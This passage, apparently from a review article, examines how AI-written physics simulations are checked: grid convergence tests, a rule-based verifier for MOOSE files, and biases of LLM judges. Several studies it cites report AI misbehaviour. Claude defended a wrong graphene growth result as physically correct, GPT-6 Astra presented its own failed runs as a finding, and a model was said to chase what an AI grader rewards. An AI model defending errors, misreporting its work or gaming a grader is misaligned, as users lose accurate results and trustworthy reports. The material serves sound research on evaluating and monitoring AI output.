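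The third case is more debatable. A model simulated flow past obstacles, and on its first grid the normalized difference in velocity from the next finer grid was 0.35, within the loose target of 0.60. The model kept doubling the resolution anyway, until the finest run failed at about 15,000 times the initial amount of computation. Cao and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the instruction to keep computation down. That is fair for the task as set, but the first grid was hardly accurate. The difference fell from 0.35 to 0.21 and 0.14 on successive grids, then rose to 0.19 and 0.26, possibly because the flow is unsteady, which lets small differences grow with time. The tool reported convergence for all five grids, so a judge that looked only at that result would have missed the rise.

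### A grid test with too small a step

Somasekharan and colleagues also built a grid test into AI CFD Scientist. The system makes a second grid that is about 10 per cent finer near the walls and 5 per cent finer elsewhere, runs both with the same settings, and compares velocity, pressure, wall friction and forces. If a quantity changes by more than 5 per cent, the system marks it for Richardson extrapolation and a grid convergence index. Otherwise it keeps the original grid.

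The weakness of this test is that two nearly identical grids give nearly identical answers, whether or not the answers are accurate. Suppose the original grid has an error E, the method has order p, and the second grid's spacing is smaller by a factor r. The error on the second grid is then E/rᵖ, and the change between the two runs is

E(1 − 1/rᵖ)

For a second-order method and a grid with 10 per cent more cells in every direction, r is 1.1 and the change is only 17 per cent of E. A change of 5 per cent therefore corresponds to an error of about 29 per cent. Here is the error on the original grid that a 5 per cent change can hide at other ratios:

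| Ratio r | Second-order method | First-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 54% | 105% |
| 1.1 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.3 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 10% |

The row for 1.05 applies where the error comes mainly from the region away from the walls. The careful analysis runs only on quantities that fail the crude test, so it can't catch errors that the crude test misses.

The standard advice is to refine the grid more between runs. A procedure published in the *Journal of Fluids Engineering* in 2008 recommends a refinement ratio above 1.3, a figure based on experience, not on a derivation. A ratio of 1.3 means about 1.7 times as many cells in two dimensions and 2.2 times as many in three, so the test takes more computation. A system without the capacity for that could tighten the threshold instead. With a ratio of 1.1 and a second-order method, the result must change by less than 0.9 per cent between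 grids to keep the error below 5 per cent. But changes that small are hard to separate from the error of a solver that stopped slightly early.

For a sample paper it wrote about flow over a row of hills, AI CFD Scientist ran the simulation on three grids, changing the cell counts by 10 per cent near the walls and 5 per cent elsewhere. Between the middle grid and the finest, the largest change was 2.47 per cent, in the peak friction on the lower wall, and the paper concluded that the middle grid was sufficient. At a refinement ratio of 1.1, a change of that size is compatible with an error of 14 per cent.

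The paper also doesn't address a problem in its own table. The average friction coefficient was 0.005427 on the coarsest grid, 0.005482 on the middle one and 0.005457 on the finest, so it rose and then fell. The formula for the observed order would therefore need the logarithm of a negative number, so these three runs can't yield an order or a Richardson estimate. The changes are small, and the average may well be accurate, but the runs don't show it converging. The system compared the numbers correctly, but it had chosen a weak test and concluded too much from the result.

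Grid error matters most when the finding is small. AI CFD Scientist's 44 rounds of changes to a turbulence model reduced the error in wall friction by 7.89 per cent. The grid passed its test because friction changed by less than 2 per cent, but at a ratio of 1.1 that could still leave an error of about 12 per cent. Some of the adjustments act on patches of wall less than a tenth of a hill height wide, so they may partly correct for grid error instead of error in the turbulence model. Rerunning the original and adjusted models on a grid with half the spacing would show how much of the improvement remains.

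## Can a model check that the boundary conditions and equations are the ones requested?

If a user asks for one end of a rod to be in an ice bath and the simulation file insulates that end instead, a grid test can't reveal the error. Someone has to compare the file with the request.

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, MooseBench, to measure how often the two disagree. It contains 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each with a matching MOOSE input file written by an expert. The requests cover heat conduction, flow through porous rock, elastic and permanent deformation, and the growth of one phase of a material into another. One medium-difficulty request describes a substance spreading through a one-metre square. The concentration stays at zero on the left edge, the substance enters through the right edge at a constant rate, and nothing crosses the top or bottom. The simulation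 starts with zero concentration everywhere and covers two seconds.

### Reading the problem back from the file

The researchers compare each file with its reference using a program they call the verifier. It involves no language model and doesn't need to run the simulation, because the objects in a MOOSE file already spell out the problem. The verifier takes three steps:

1. It looks up every object in a table of about 130 term types and 16 boundary-condition types, and traces each coefficient to the material that supplies it. The result is a list of terms, boundary conditions and initial conditions, plus whether the problem is steady or changes with time.
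2. It puts this list and the reference list into a standard form. If a file splits one diffusion term into two, for example, the verifier adds them together again.
3. It pairs the items on the two lists and compares them. A term must have the right coefficient and act on the right variable, and a boundary condition must have the right type and value. Numbers must agree to one part in a million.

The verifier marks each comparison as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item is unresolved if the verifier can't read it, for instance because the object isn't in its table. Two formulas that are written differently are also unresolved, because the verifier doesn't do the algebra to check whether they are equal. A file passes only if every comparison is satisfied and nothing is left unread.

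The porous rock from the first section shows how this catches a missing line. MOOSE doesn't solve the pressure equation directly. It multiplies the equation by a weighting function ψ and integrates over the rock, which gives

∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ)∇p dV − ∫ ψ (K/μ) ∂p/∂n dS = 0

where p is the pressure, K the permeability and μ the viscosity. The first integral covers the inside of the rock and comes from the equation's object. The second covers the surface, and a boundary object has to supply it wherever fluid flows in or out at a set rate. On a side with no boundary object, the second integral is simply absent. The solver then looks for a pressure that makes the first integral zero for every choice of ψ. Integrating by parts shows that this is only possible if (K/μ) ∂p/∂n is zero on that side, so no fluid crosses it.

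Suppose a model omits the object that sets the pressure to zero on the right. In the intended problem, the pressure falls steadily from one million pascals to zero, and if the rock is a metre long, fluid seeps through at a millimetre per second. Without that object, the right side is sealed, so the pressure is one million pascals everywhere and nothing flows. The solver still converges without an error. The verifier reports a violation because the reference has a fixed pressure on the right and the file has no matching condition.

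Some omissions don't show in the result, although an engineer might notice one that produces a pressure map in a single colour. A test request in *MOOSEnger* describes a metal plate, one metre square, that starts at the temperature of the surrounding air. The left edge is heated to 400 kelvin and the other three lose heat to the air for 50 seconds. With the properties given, heat travels only a few centimetres in that time. The right edge is still at air temperature, so it loses no heat, and deleting its boundary condition doesn't change the answer. Anyone who later reused the incomplete file for a run of several days would get a wrong result.

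### Testing the verifier

Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the expert files. First they made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two. None of these changed the verifier's verdict. A simpler program that compared the files object by object flagged 742 of them, all except the reorderings.

The researchers then made 1,313 harmful changes by deleting terms, doubling coefficients, reversing the signs of reaction terms and altering boundary conditions. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 (98 per cent), including all 432 changes to the type or value of a boundary condition. Another 9 came out as unresolved, and 18 left no equation that the verifier could reconstruct.

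These figures are excellent, but the test favoured the verifier. The standard form was designed to handle the kinds of harmless rewrites that were tested, and every altered file was made from a reference that the verifier could already read. The comparison is literal, so a correct file with different units or mirrored geometry would cause a false alarm. The verifier doesn't check the grid or the solver.

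### How often models write the wrong problem

In May 2026, the researchers gave the 220 requests to three models, which each had one attempt per request. In November they tested newer models in a slightly different way, asking each to write down the specification it had understood before it wrote the file. The table covers only the files that ran:

| Model | Violated the reference | Share | Passed every check | Unresolved items only |
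|---|---|---|---|---|
| *May, file only* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 of 145 | 41% | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66 of 112 | 59% | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55 of 91 | 60% | 30 | 6 |
| *November, specification first* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 of 132 | 57% | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52 of 78 | 67% | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73 of 110 | 66% | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97 of 143 | 68% | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 of 133 | 30% | 75 | 18 |

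Files counted as "ran" include those that only started to solve. Of the first three models' files that ran to completion, 39 to 56 per cent still violated the reference. The GPT models were tested with reasoning switched off and no access to documentation, so they may make fewer errors with both.

These rates affect what share of the files a judge accepts are faulty. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of faulty files and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. If 68 per cent of the files it screens are faulty, as with GPT-6 Sol, 19 per cent of those it accepts will still be faulty. With GPT-6.1 Terra's 30 per cent, the share falls to about 5 per cent.

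The first three models produced 180 violating files between them. Many had more than one kind of error:

| Kind of violation | Files, of 180 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 104 | 58% |
| Boundary condition | 83 | 46% |
| Missing, extra or wrong term | 30 | 17% |
| Initial condition | 24 | 13% |
| Material law | 14 | 8% |
| Only the size of the region or the length of the run | 7 | 4% |

The types of error varied by model. Boundary conditions were wrong in 56 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's violating files and coefficients in 31 per cent. Coefficients were the main problem for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong in 70 and 73 per cent of their violating files respectively, while boundary conditions were wrong in 42 and 40 per cent.

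A file can differ from the reference and still give the same solution, so Song and colleagues also ran the files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions. Of the 63 violating files they could compare, 56 gave a solution that was off by more than 1 per cent, as did 6 of the 48 files that had passed every check. The median error among the violating files was 1.93 times the size of the reference solution, which is worse than returning zero everywhere, compared with less than 0.01 per cent among the passing files.

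If an error above 1 per cent counts as a fault, the verifier detected 90 per cent of the faulty files (56 of 62) and had a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent (7 of 49). Two of the six faulty files it missed were off by about 100 per cent, although their equations matched the reference exactly. The solution contained a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, and both the model's grid and the expert's were too coarse to resolve it, so neither answer was reliable. One of the seven false alarms was a file that described an elastic bar with a mathematically equivalent diffusion equation and got the right answer.

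Most of the 294 files in this test were never compared with the reference. Many failed to run, and others covered a different region or time span or couldn't be matched to the reference. The rates therefore describe only the files that came closest to working.

### A language model as the judge of agreement

*MOOSEnger* uses a language model as the judge for a similar comparison. Only requirements stated explicitly in the request are binding, and the judge is told to be lenient about output settings. In the test with manufactured solutions, the judge approved all ten files written by Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, but two of them then failed in MOOSE.

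One of the two files described diffusion in a square with all four edges insulated. Adding any constant to a solution of this problem gives another solution, so the request also fixed the average value at 2. The file's constraint on the average was configured wrongly, and the solver stopped after 50 iterations without reaching a solution. The other file, for a fluid flow, had function names in boundary-condition fields that accept only numbers.

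In both cases the judge confirmed that the right kind of object was present but didn't detect that it wouldn't work. These two faults were exposed because they stopped the solver's run. But a wrongly set constraint could get past such a judge and still let the run converge, and most users have no exact solution to compare the result with. Song and colleagues' verifier can't interpret constraints of this kind either, but it would have listed this one as unresolved.

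Ten approvals also don't show that the judge can reject anything, and the requests were so complete that they left little room for misunderstanding.

### Can a model repair its own file?

Song and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model correct its mistakes. Seven models each read a request, wrote down the specification and produced a first file. The researchers then compared four conditions, all starting from that same file:

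- **No feedback.** The first file stands as it is.
- **Self-check.** The model reviews its file against the request and its own specification.
- **Runtime log.** The model receives MOOSE's messages from a trial run.
- **Verifier's report.** The model receives a list of the differences between its file and its own specification, with unresolved items listed separately.

In the last three conditions, the model had one chance to revise the file, and the researchers kept the revision even if it was worse. They scored each file by the share of checks it satisfied against the expert reference, giving more weight to serious errors such as a missing time derivative. The table shows the average score out of 100 for the first file and the change after each kind of feedback:

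| Model | First file | Self-check | Runtime log | Verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.9 | +0.4 | +1.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79.3 | +2.1 | −1.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.3 | +6.0 | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.6 |

In the self-check, an LLM judges its own output. This barely helped the five GPT models, although their output contained many errors. Feedback from the log helped little more, as expected, because a missing boundary condition produces no message. The two Qwen models improved with all three kinds of feedback, but mainly because their first files were often too garbled to interpret.

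The verifier's report made three of the models worse, even though the verifier itself is very accurate. It compared each file with the specification the model had written from the request, because a real user would have no expert reference. If that specification is wrong, the report can introduce an error. For example, if the user asks for a conductivity of 1 and the model writes 1.1 in its specification but 1 in the file, the report lists 1.1 as the correct value, and the model changes a correct file to match.

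GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the model removed a violation the report had listed, but the revised file had new errors when compared with the expert reference. The same happened in 30 of the 54 cases where GPT-5.4's file got worse. After the self-check, it happened in no more than two cases for either model. A test run wouldn't have revealed the damage, because slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after the self-check (143 against 138).

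The average quality of a model's specifications doesn't explain which models improved and which got worse. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications and was still among the models whose results fell most. Whether the specification is better than the file may matter more. Scored in the same way, GPT-6 Luna's specifications averaged 66, ten points below its files, so the report could often have replaced something right with something wrong. The Qwen models' specifications scored poorly, at 53 and 56, but their files scored far lower.

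### Correcting the specification step by step

To confirm the cause, the researchers repaired the specifications of three models in stages. They listed every entry that disagreed with the expert reference and corrected a third of them, then two thirds, then all that they could match. At each stage, the model got both the self-check and the report with the same improved specification. The table shows how many points the report gained or lost compared with the self-check:

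| Share of errors corrected | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.7 | −1.8 | −4.8 |
| One third | 0.0 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Two thirds | +2.6 | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| All | +3.8 | +4.7 | +1.2 |

The report improved for all three models at every step as errors were corrected. For GPT-5.4 mini, it was already ahead of the self-check when a third of the errors had been corrected, but for GPT-6 Luna it pulled ahead only when nearly all of them had been. In a separate test with the full expert reference, the report also beat the self-check for GPT-6 Sol, by 2.5 points.

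From the first stage to the last, the same corrections raised the self-check's score by only 1.0 to 3.9 points, compared with 7.7 to 10.4 for the report. So even with a much better specification, a model often failed to detect where its own file departed from it. It did better when a program made the comparison and gave it a list of the differences. These models again had reasoning switched off, which probably hurts line-by-line comparison more than most tasks.

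### Where the specification goes wrong

A correct specification is therefore valuable, but both people and models make mistakes when writing one. The 38 sign errors in Song and colleagues' own references came from a MOOSE convention in which a reaction term with a positive coefficient consumes the substance. Until the researchers fixed them, the verifier would have flagged files with the right sign and passed files with the wrong one.

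A user's request can also contradict itself or leave something out. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) describes an agent that sets up simulations of particle collisions from plain-language requests. The agent preserved the requested physics in 57 of 62 valid requests, and the other five reached the approval step with the wrong physics. It did much worse on ambiguous or contradictory requests, where it sometimes missed the contradiction, chose a default without asking, or reduced a requested series of runs to a single one.

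Omissions seem especially hard to notice. *SLR-Eval* (2026) asked agents to review proposals for real software systems and compared their criticisms with known deficiencies. More than half of the deficiencies were omissions, and the agents did worst on these, meeting 22.8 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better on ambiguities and inconsistencies in the text. Software proposals aren't simulations, but Castro and colleagues found a similar failure with the carbon dioxide device, where the agent never noticed that a diffusion correction was missing throughout the text.

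One remedy is to show the user the specification before checking anything against it. Song and colleagues already prompt the model to leave unstated values blank and list what is missing. A user could fill in those blanks and correct a misread coefficient much faster than they could read a MOOSE file.

### When the model defends the error

In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model had one chance to review its work, but *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a much longer exchange. In April and May 2026, a researcher with no experience of MOOSE or the process being modeled built a simulation of graphene growing on copper foil in a furnace. Methane flows over the hot foil and leaves a layer of carbon one atom thick. The researcher worked in six stages, starting with temperature alone and ending with the full chemistry, and used both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which was later replaced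 by GPT-5.5.

The study sorts the failures into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT left out the copper foil |
| Missing physics | Claude left out the factor that slows growth as the foil fills up |
| Unsuitable software object | The object for gas transport did not accept a density |
| Form of the equation | Both models used a transport equation for gas of constant density |
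| Units and values | GPT set the inlet velocity about four times too high |
| Numerical stability | The covered share of the foil rose above 100 per cent |
| Links between parts of the model | Claude fixed the methane level at the foil, so the reaction ignored the gas around it |
| Confident misvalidation | Claude argued that a wrong result was physically correct |

The equation for constant density produced what the study calls a false summit, a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. The correct equation tracks the mass of methane that the gas carries, ρuY, where ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y methane's share of its mass. The models tracked uY instead. Because the gas thins about fourfold and speeds up as it heats, the shorter equation removes methane that should still be there. This loss appears in the hot zone next to the foil, where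 a real reaction would also use up methane. Switching the reaction off exposes the error, because methane's share should then be the same everywhere.

The wrong inlet velocity is an example of what the study calls silent drift. GPT used 14.6 metres per second, but a short calculation gives 3.45. The gas enters at 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, measured at standard conditions. At the furnace's low pressure and 300 kelvin, it expands about 1,040-fold, to 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives the correct velocity. GPT's value is 4.2 times as high, which is also the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature, so GPT probably calculated the velocity of the hot gas and applied it at the cold inlet.

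This error in a boundary value remained through 13 further prompts. The check at that stage required the velocity in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet velocity, which is true of smooth flow at any speed.

The last category is the most relevant to LLM judges. In one version of Claude's model, the foil was 98.5 per cent covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The file had an inverted formula for the gas density, among other faults. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude explained it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas arrives. Asked twice more, it reached the same conclusion, first with a more detailed version of the argument and then with a new framing. Mass balanced almost perfectly throughout, and a person found the faults only by checking the equations term by term.

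Giving the models explicit requirements from the literature, such as the exact form of the transport equation, cut the prompts needed for the final stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. It didn't stop them from defending wrong results, which happened in three of the four combinations of model and guidance. One person ran this single project and also classified the failures, so we can't tell from it how common such behaviour is. These failures are still a good reason not to ask the model that wrote a simulation whether its equations are complete.

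### Two valid settings with different consequences

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, describe a case where, unlike in the earlier examples, the request doesn't determine whether a boundary condition is right. They asked eight models to write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The hardest of the three tasks was to simulate one block of niobium hitting another at two kilometres per second. Each model made ten attempts at it, and only one of the 80 scripts was fully correct.

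The request was for free boundaries in the direction of the impact, and LAMMPS offers two settings that fit. A fixed boundary keeps the simulated box the same size, so the script has to leave enough room for the atoms that the impact ejects. A shrink-wrapped boundary moves with the outermost atoms and needs no extra room. A judge that compares the boundary line with the request would accept either setting, but the fixed one is right only if the box is large enough, which depends on other lines of the script and on how far the atoms will travel.

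A short trial run is unlikely to help check the boundary conditions. Holbrook and colleagues ran each script for only ten steps to find errors with little compute. With a typical step of one femtosecond, the projectile moves a fifth of an ångström in ten steps, less than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so nothing has reached the edge of the box when the run ends.

The researchers also packaged their automatic checks as a tool that a model could call while writing a script. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each tried the three tasks once with this tool, and an expert judged five of the six scripts correct. The sixth, Sonnet's script for the impact, passed every automatic stage but multiplied the box's dimensions by the crystal's spacing one time too many, which made the box 3.3 times too large in each direction. The commands were valid and the script ran, so only someone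 who looked at the system's size or the quantities it produced could have noticed the error.

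## Does the verdict depend on the prompt, the judging model or who wrote the simulation?

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of two simulations in the prompt, a confident cover note, or the name of the model that wrote the simulations, even though none of these affects which simulation is right. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary programming problems, where running tests shows which program is correct. This section has to use this evidence in place of evidence on simulations.

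### The same code with a different note

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each pair with one correct and one wrong. The tasks were to write a program, repair one or write a test for one. The judge first wrote its own solution, then compared both answers with it and named the better one. The researchers swapped the order of the answers to see whether the judge's choice changed. They also added a one-line note about the first answer, for example that it "communicates in a confident, constructive tone", without changing any code.

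The paper tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, and an unspecified GPT model. The GPT accuracies are unusable. On the program-writing task, they are exactly 12.48 percentage points above Qwen3-4B's with every note and with no note. The gap is also constant within each of the other two tasks, though its size differs. Separate measurements would not keep the same gap to two decimal places, so the rest of the paper also calls for some caution. Qwen3-4B gave a readable verdict on only 44 per cent of items, compared with about 99 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder.

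The published accuracies show how often each model chose the first answer on the program-writing task. A good judge would choose it often when it is correct and rarely when it is wrong:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder, first correct | Qwen2.5-Coder, first wrong | Qwen3-4B, first correct | Qwen3-4B, first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% | 68% | 25% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 92% | 76% | 33% |
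| Refined revision | 87% | 83% | 77% | 35% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% | 72% | 28% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% | 58% | 20% |
| By the judge's own model family | 64% | 54% | 67% | 26% |

Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder favoured the first answer and could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen3-4B favoured the second answer, and its accuracy was 68 per cent when the correct answer came first and 75 per cent when it came second. The gap was under one percentage point on easy pairs and 12 points on hard ones, so order seems to matter most when the model can't tell which answer is better.

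The note about a confident tone made Qwen2.5-Coder choose the first answer more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it was correct. A study that always put the correct answer first would have reported a rise in accuracy from 61 to 93 per cent.

The note about length counted against the answer it described, whereas the usual worry is that judges favour long answers. But the note was only a label, so the result doesn't show how a judge reacts to an answer that actually contains a long explanation. The matching note also called the other answer "concise" and "to-the-point", which is praise for a program.

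A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, including the letter of the winning answer, and every word in the prompt can shift that probability. On one hard pair with the correct answer first, the note about tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder's probability of choosing that answer from 1 to 71 per cent. The stated reasons can change too. In one example, Qwen3-4B rejected a correct program on the grounds that it might miss the best solution, but called the same program correct and efficient when a note credited it with step-by-step reasoning.

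Zhao and colleagues recommend using neutral prompts and testing the options in both orders. Averaging over both orders cancels a bias towards one position, but it can't make a judge better at telling the options apart. Qwen2.5-Coder's average accuracy without a note is 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

Most of the simulation judges described so far assess one result at a time, so the order of candidates matters only if a system picks the best of several runs. The order of criteria in a rubric might have a similar effect, but the audit didn't test that, so shuffling the criteria is an unproven precaution.

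Cover notes are a more common problem, because coding agents usually hand over their work with a confident summary. A designer can withhold the summary and give the judge only the specification, the files and the output. Removing code comments may also help, since misleading ones badly impaired the weakest judge in the Solver2System tests. But comments are sometimes the only record of what the author intended, so without them the judge needs a specification that states that intent.

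### The same prompt with a different verdict

Even an identical prompt can produce different verdicts, because models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. Zhao and colleagues ran every comparison twice. Without a note, the share of verdicts that stayed the same was:

| Task | Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 59% | 84% |
| Repairing a program | 66% | 91% |
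| Writing a test | 50% | 71% |

Qwen2.5-Coder's repeated verdicts on the same test agree only about half the time, as coin tosses would, so a single verdict from it is almost useless.

High repeatability doesn't mean high accuracy, though. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder's repeatability on the program-writing task rose from 59 to 86 per cent. Suppose a judge ignores the code and picks the first answer with probability q. It gives the same verdict twice with probability

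q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.92, this is 85 per cent, almost exactly the measured figure. The model had become consistent by following the note.

Running the judge several times is still useful, because a verdict that keeps changing marks a case the judge can't decide. But repetition can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. AutoCred, for example, gave a high score in all seven runs to the asset-price simulation that lacked the required effect.

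### Does a judge prefer its own work?

A model that writes a simulation and then judges it may favour its own work. A test for this bias has to control for quality, because a good model may prefer its own work when that work is better. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a hiring study that controlled for quality and found that models still preferred résumés they had written.

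One possible reason models favor their own work is that they recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports 2024 experiments in which GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries of articles. Another possible reason is that a model makes the choices it considers right, so it also considers them right when judging.

More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. The strength of self-preference varies a lot between tasks. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models score stories and found that they favoured their own family only slightly.

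Hiding the author's name is unlikely to solve the problem. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, telling the judge that its own model family had written the first program hardly changed how often it chose that program. The test isolates the effect of the name, because the label was only part of the prompt and neither Qwen model had necessarily written the code. Any preference based on style or reasoning would remain without the name.

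### When the author and the judge share a mistake

A judging model can approve its own mistakes even if it has no bias toward its own work. A model that has learned MOOSE's sign convention for reaction terms incorrectly will write the wrong sign, and a judge with the same error will accept that sign as correct.

Suppose 20 per cent of simulations are faulty and the judge has a detection rate of 80 per cent, measured on faults from many sources. If its misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, it accepts a fifth of the faulty runs, which is 4 per cent of all runs. If the author makes only mistakes that the judge shares, the judge catches none of them, and 20 per cent of all runs are faulty and accepted. Between these extremes, let s be the share of the author's faults that come from shared mistakes. With p for the fault rate and d for the detection rate on all other faults, the share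 of runs that are faulty and accepted is

p[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

With s at one half, this is 12 per cent, three times the figure for independent errors. A detection rate measured on planted faults, or on another model's faults, can therefore be far too high for the simulations the judge will check.

The extreme case is a model reviewing its own work. When the models in the MOOSE experiment checked their own files, the GPT models barely improved them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar failure at the research organization Epoch AI, where GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, much as someone might report a numerical artefact as a physical effect.

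Different models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another, with 349 models and more answers per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

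The agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of that could come from errors in the answer key, since two good models that both reject a wrong key will often give the same answer and both be marked wrong. Models' errors overlap similarly in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

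Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly.

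None of these studies used simulations, which can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question, so two models may make the same mistake less often. But a judge can overlook a mistake it wouldn't have made itself, and so approve it. The graphene project offers a small example from simulation. Claude and GPT both used the same wrong transport equation, so either might well have approved the other's equations.

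### Another model, or several

Models from the same company tend to share more errors, so using a judge from another company should help somewhat. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller one, sharing a company added only about 2 points. Most of the overlap would therefore remain after switching companies.

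Another option is to use several judges and accept a simulation only if all of them approve it. If 20 per cent of runs are faulty and each judge catches 80 per cent of those, adding a second judge with independent errors would reduce the share of all runs that are faulty but accepted from 4 to 0.8 per cent. It would also increase false alarms. If each judge rejects 10 per cent of sound runs, the pair would reject 19 per cent. If the two judges make identical errors, neither rate changes.

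The average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, gives an estimate of how much a panel of k judges is worth in independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, so no voting rule could have corrected those verdicts. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

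*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family were clearly more alike, but the ten were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent judges.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In the study of Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, while a vote of 15 models got only 84.3 per cent right. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. The weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. Some models also add very little to a panel of code reviewers. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness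 of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight now-old models, accepted half of the incorrect programs it reviewed. The smaller models did substantially worse.

Disagreement between judges is often more informative than agreement. If one judge in a panel flags a boundary condition, a person can check that line of the file, but unanimous approval from nine related models may be little better than approval from two. Unanimous criticism also needs checking, because CMIP-Forge's reviewers raised the same false objections.

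### Revising until the judge approves

Many systems send a rejected simulation back to its author and try again, which changes what an approval means. In a single pass, the judge with an 80 per cent detection rate would accept faulty runs amounting to 4 per cent of the total and reject the other 16 per cent. In a loop, those 16 per cent come back. Suppose each revision truly removes the fault with probability g, the judge's verdicts are independent, and the loop continues until every run passes. The probability that a run with a fault ends up accepted with it is

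(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − g))

If half of the revisions work, a third of the faulty runs are eventually accepted with the fault still present, which is 6.7 per cent of all runs. If only one revision in ten works, the figure is 14 per cent. If none works, all the faulty runs are eventually accepted, which is 20 per cent of all runs. The result depends heavily on how well the author repairs faults, which the judge's detection rate doesn't measure.

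Random variation between verdicts makes this worse, because an author can resubmit the same simulation until the judge approves it. Recording the number of attempts would help a user tell approval on the first attempt from approval on the tenth.

An author that reads the judge's criticism can win approval more often than by chance, by changing whatever the judge objected to without fixing the physics. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one commentator's opinion, rather than a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

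In the finite-element study with a separate coder and tester, the loop between them reduced the number of wrong programs. But the testers eventually approved every program, so their approval did not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. The coder and tester came from different companies, so using different model families was not enough to protect against problems that both found hard, such as the unusual plate element.

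In Shende and Camburn's animation system, the judge that approved the animations also supplied the success scores. A better test would give the finished animations to a person, or to a judge that had no part in the revisions.

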